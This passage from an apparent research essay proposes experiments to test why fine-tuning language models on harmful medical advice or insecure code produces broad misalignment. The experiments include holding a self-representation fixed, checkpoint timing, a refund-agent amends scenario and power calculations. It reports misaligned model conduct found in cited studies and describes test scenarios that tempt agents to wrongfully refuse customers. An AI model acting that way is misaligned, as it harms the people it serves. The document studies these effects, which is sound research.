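### Holding a self-representation fixed during training

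The most direct test is to stop training from changing the model's representation of itself. Nobody has yet isolated such a representation, so the experiment has to begin by looking for one:

1. Have the model process the same answers after a description of the assistant as reckless and after a description of it as careful. The difference in activity gives a direction.
2. Repeat this for MedBot, Dr Crane and the user.
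3. Remove from the assistant's direction everything it shares with the others. What remains is a candidate for a self-specific representation.
4. Check that changing it alters the model's answers about itself but not its portrayal of other characters.
5. Train the model on harmful advice while holding activity along this direction at its original level, then remove the restriction and test the model.

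If nothing remains after step 3, or what remains fails the check in step 4, that would itself count against self-description.

Other copies train with either a random direction or a general "bad character" direction held fixed. If the self-description explanation is right, holding the self-specific direction fixed should prevent much more misalignment than holding a random one fixed. Under character inference, that advantage over random directions should appear mainly when the bad-character direction is held fixed.

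Nadaf has already run the bad-character part. Removing reckless-speaker directions throughout training prevented misalignment, while removing random ones did not. The random control removed the same number of directions at the same layers, but Nadaf did not match how much of the model's activity they carried. Removing directions that carry more activity disturbs a network more, so the two removals may not have been equally disruptive. Nadaf also used only one random set, and a proper control would use many.

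Another of Nadaf's experiments restricted which weight changes training could make. Blocking the changes associated with misalignment reduced the model's preference for a fixed set of misaligned answers over aligned ones by 0.54 on a logarithmic scale, while blocking a random set of changes reduced it by 0.15. The targeted restriction also removed more than half of the model's measured ability to write as a competent bad character on request, but the random one left that ability intact. If keeping a supposed self-representation unchanged had the same side effect, the result would be weak evidence about the self.

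How researchers intervene also matters, since steering a small Qwen model away from a bad persona during training made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found the same in a larger Qwen model, where misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. Equally strong pushes in random directions did not increase misalignment in either model, and both results held up in three training runs. Holding a direction at its original level is gentler and may not have the same effect, but researchers should check whether training has produced misalignment in another way.

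Tagade and colleagues used a cruder way to alter a model's relation to itself: before the harmful training, they trained models to tell their own news summaries from Claude's. This reduced later misalignment in most cases and never made it much worse, whereas some other preparatory training did. When they assigned the "correct" answers at random, later misalignment increased in both open models tested. They conclude that a weakened identity contributes to misalignment. But training on random answers may increase misalignment whatever the question is, so the experiment needs a control that uses random answers to a different question, such as which summary is longer.

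### What "60% mediated" would mean

Suppose researchers find a self-representation and hold it fixed. They will want to know how much of the misalignment it carries. The standard formula divides the effect of training in two:

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

The indirect effect goes through the mediator, here the self-representation, and the direct effect goes through everything else. If Y is the rate of misaligned answers, then

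total effect = [Y(bad data, changed self) − Y(bad data, original self)] + [Y(bad data, original self) − Y(good data, original self)]

The first bracket, the indirect effect, compares two models trained on the same bad data, one with the self-representation that this data produces and one with the self-representation that good data would have left in place.

Researchers who studied people had to assume that no third factor affected both self-concept and conduct. For language models that assumption is hopeless, because general malice is exactly such a factor. Holding the representation fixed gets around this problem, but requires other assumptions:

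- The groups differ only in their data and the intervention.
- The intervention changes the self-representation and nothing else that affects conduct.
- It keeps the representation where good training would have left it.
- Training does not compensate by finding a route that it would not otherwise have used.

In an invented example, 20% of a model's answers are misaligned after training on bad advice. The share falls to 8% when the self-representation is held fixed, and to 15% under an equally large random restriction. After training on good advice, none of the model's answers are misaligned.

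The simple calculation, which ignores the random restriction, gives an indirect effect of 20 − 8 = 12 points and a direct effect of 8 points, so the self-representation seems to account for 12/20, or 60%, of the total effect.

But the random restriction, which had nothing to do with the self, also prevented 5 points of misalignment. Interfering with training can make it less effective in general. If holding the self-representation fixed has the same side effect, only 15 − 8 = 7 points, or 35% of the total, depend on what the representation is about. If the side effect instead reduces all misalignment by a quarter, the 7 points should be compared with the 15% that remains, which gives 7/15, or 47%. We can't tell from the experiment which calculation is right, but both give less than 60%.

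The share could fall further. Suppose the direction also contains some general representation of bad characters. If the researchers removed that part and held the rest fixed, misalignment might be 14%, only 1 point from the result with the random restriction.

Chance variation makes the figure still less certain. Suppose each rate is an average over four training runs, and that runs in the same group have a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference is then about 0 to 14 points, so the self-representation could account for anywhere from almost none to about 70% of the original 20% rate.

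Even accurate percentages need not add up to 100%. If misalignment requires both a changed self-representation and a changed view of the user, holding either one fixed could prevent all of it, so each would appear to account for 100%. A representation that matters may also seem unimportant if training can easily produce misalignment another way when that representation is held fixed. It would be better to report the three misalignment rates than a single percentage.

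### Whether self-description or conduct changes first

If a change in the model's self-description causes its bad conduct, the change can't come after the conduct. This experiment would save a copy of the model after every few training steps and take all four measurements on each copy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved frequent copies and found that most misalignment appeared after the model had nearly learned the coding task, but did not measure self-description.

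Rare misaligned answers are harder to detect than a small drift in self-ratings, so self-description could seem to change before behavior even if both changed at the same time.

Researchers can reduce this problem by recording probabilities instead of sampling answers. They would measure conduct by tracking how likely the model is to give each of a fixed set of good and bad answers, and self-description by doing the same with good and bad statements about itself. Nadaf used such a measure to calculate how the first training step would affect conduct. The calculation correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with later changes in the same measure, over as many as 375 steps. Some change in conduct therefore apparently begins at once. But the correlation was similar for insecure code with an educational request, so it mostly reflects which test questions are easy to shift.

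Training should also be slow, with a smaller step size. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs lasted only about 40 steps, which leaves little room to see the order in which changes appear. Several runs would also help, because one run could easily give a misleading order. Rao and colleagues found that their models' internal representations drifted back and forth during training, whether alignment was improving or getting worse.

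If a model's behavior clearly changes before its self-description does, self-description is not the cause, at least at the start. If self-description changes first, that is weaker evidence that it is the cause, because one change can precede another without causing it. Researchers could test this by taking a copy of the model whose self-description has changed but whose behavior has not, restoring the original self-description, and continuing the harmful training. If behavior then worsens on the usual schedule, the early change in self-description made no difference to it.

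### Models with no assistant identity

A model that has only been pretrained has no settled character. If misalignment depends on a self-concept, training on harmful advice should have a narrower effect on such a model.

Researchers would train copies of a pretrained model on dialogues in which one speaker gives harmful medical advice. They would label that speaker "Assistant", "Dr Crane" or "Speaker B", then have the model answer questions on unrelated subjects as that speaker. They would first train some copies on a few hundred descriptions of Speaker B as a careful AI system, to give that speaker an identity that the harmful advice could damage. They would train other copies on descriptions of someone else instead.

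If self-description is right, giving Speaker B an identity should broaden the misalignment. If character inference is right, the misalignment should be broad even without an identity, because the network should predict that anyone who gives vicious medical advice will be vicious about other things. If weakened restraints are the explanation, little should change in any version, because chat training hasn't yet added the restraints.

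Pretrained models can become misaligned, though Betley and colleagues saw this mainly when the label was "Assistant", which suggests that the label already carries some identity. Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant effect of insecure code in two pretrained models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, but in only one of two runs for each. Their test should suit this experiment because it asks models to complete sentences, which doesn't require chat training.

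Tagade and colleagues report that removing the system prompt that states a model's identity substantially reduced emergent misalignment. The self-description explanation would predict this result, but a constant instruction can also become a cue for bad behaviour regardless of its content.

A deeper problem is that pretraining text is full of AI assistants. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose pretraining data differed in its portrayal of AI. All four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets, including the model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI. Changing the portrayal of AI in pretraining data is therefore not enough to protect a model. But these models had also had chat training, so the results don't show what happens to a model that has never had an assistant's role. Testing that would require pretraining a small model on text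 with the AI assistants removed, which is expensive and may produce a model too weak to show the effect.

### A chance to make amends

People sometimes behave better after doing something wrong. None of the other experiments tests whether language models do the same. If a model did, that would fit the theory of moral credits far better than it would fit emergent misalignment.

An experiment within a single conversation could have an AI agent handle refunds for a shop that has a savings target. Half of the agents would get a refund request from a customer the shop owes, and the other half would get one from a customer it doesn't owe. The target gives the agent an incentive to refuse, but the agent isn't told to refuse, because an order would give it an excuse. Later, the agent notices that the shop has overcharged another customer, who hasn't complained. Correcting the overcharge would use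 up some of the savings. The experiment would measure how often the agents in each group correct it.

A third group of agents would see the same wrongful refusal in the records of an agent they replaced. This controls for the possibility that the refusal only shows agents what the shop expects. Some agents will pay the refund despite the temptation not to. Researchers should still include them when comparing the groups, because leaving them out would undo the random assignment.

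To test the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would repeat the experiment with copies of the model trained on harmful or good medical advice. A fine-tuned model doesn't normally remember its training examples as things it once did, so it has no particular act to make up for. One version of the experiment should therefore show the model some of its own bad answers to patients before it deals with the shop.

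Two studies have tried parts of the conversational version. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to act as a person such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt also described something good, neutral or bad that Alex had done before. These histories changed the models' choices, and stronger histories had different effects from weaker ones. But because the past actions were Alex's rather than the model's own, the models may have been predicting what someone like Alex would do next, which is character inference applied to a person in a story.

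In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They told the copies how the previous round had gone, let them apologise, and then had them choose again. In one version, a copy that apologised could also take on some of the other's penalty.

When one copy had betrayed the other, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led both sides to cooperate, while those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 did not. Claude apologised even when both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after being betrayed, then betrayed a partner who was cooperating. Apologies are a poor measure of amends, so researchers should count only acts in which the model gives something up.

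The copies in that study had not chosen the betrayal, because the researchers made up the previous round. Cooperating afterwards may also have been good strategy. In the refund experiment, the agent makes its own choice, and the overcharged customer can't reward it for the repair.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the predictions. It omits the efficiency account, which doesn't specify what the general solution is, and persona-model collapse, which doesn't explain why the assistant becomes bad. In any of the experiments, measuring how well models portray other characters would reveal a collapse.

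| Experiment | Self-description | Character inference | Weakened restraints | Resemblance to training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same advice, different speakers | Broad misalignment only when the advice is the model's own | Most from the model itself, less from another AI, least from a fictional doctor | About equal for every speaker | Depends on how closely the test prompts match the training prompts |
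| Negative self-descriptions, no harmful acts | Worse conduct | Worse conduct, and some effect from descriptions of another AI | Little change | Change mainly in answers about the model itself |
| Harmful acts, positive self-descriptions | Much less misalignment if self-ratings stay good | Somewhat less at most | Usual misalignment | Usual misalignment |
| Representation held fixed | Self-specific direction prevents more than random directions do | Bad-character direction does, self-specific direction does not | Neither prevents much | Neither prevents much |
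| Frequent checkpoints | Self-description changes no later than conduct | Both change together | Conduct changes first | Conduct changes first on questions close to the training data |
| No assistant identity | Narrow effect unless the speaker has an identity | Broad effect in whichever speaker gave the advice | Little effect | Effect follows the format |
| Chance to make amends | Only the model's own misdeed changes later conduct, in either direction | Ordinary models make amends, misaligned ones carry on | Fewer repairs after harmful training, with or without a misdeed | Worse conduct if the later task resembles the misdeed |

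The amends experiment barely tests the self-description explanation, because that explanation allows for a change in either direction. Negative self-descriptions can distinguish it from character inference only if descriptions of another AI have no effect. The two explanations' predictions differ most for harmful acts with positive self-descriptions and for the self-specific direction, so those experiments should come first.

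### Training runs, sample sizes and null results

Many effects in the human literature looked solid until other laboratories repeated them with larger samples and plans fixed in advance. Researchers studying emergent misalignment could easily repeat those mistakes by treating thousands of answers from one model as a large study.

The unit of analysis should be the training run. Two copies trained on the same data can turn out differently because of the random order of the examples, and researchers can't detect this by collecting more answers from one copy. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code twice. The effect was 0.99 points on a 10-point scale in one run and 2.06 in the other, and only the larger was significant, so a team with a single run could have reported either result. Hao and Ho used one run per model and identity, and Vetter and colleagues used one fixed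 random seed (the number that sets the random choices) throughout.

Suppose runs differ with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and 20% of answers are misaligned. With 1,000 answers from each run, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Collecting 10,000 answers from each lowers it only to 4.0. More runs help much more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups when runs have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs needed in each group is about

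15.7 × (σ / δ)² + 1

With σ at 4, detecting the 7-point difference in the worked example takes about 7 runs per group, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 29. Researchers should estimate σ from a small pilot study and use the same seeds in every group, which removes some of the variation. They also need many test questions and many random directions, because one unusual question or direction can distort a result, as one unusual run can.

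Repeating a run with a new seed doesn't show that the result holds for other models or training methods. Drake and Eberstadt trained a Qwen model on insecure code and found that 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when they adjusted only a small set of added weights, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights.

Before training begins, researchers should publish the test questions, the scoring rules, the number of runs and the result that each explanation predicts. Supporters of the rival explanations should agree to these predictions in advance, or they may reinterpret the predictions afterwards. Such commitments proved useful in Nadaf, which had committed to counting the intervention as preserving the narrow task only if performance stayed within 5 percentage points. Performance fell much further, and Nadaf reported the failure.

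The same plan should include manipulation checks. If positive self-descriptions don't keep a model's self-ratings high, its misalignment isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis. A weakness of the moral-reminder experiments is that nobody measured whether listing the commandments affected how honest people thought they were. Researchers should still report the models that fail a check, because dropping them after seeing the results would let a team keep only the models that support the conclusion it prefers.

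A null result from three runs is almost no evidence that an effect is absent, because three runs would usually miss a moderate effect. The plan should state the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points, and require enough runs for the confidence interval to exclude it. If a journal accepts the plan before any model is trained, it can then publish the result whether or not the experiment finds an effect.
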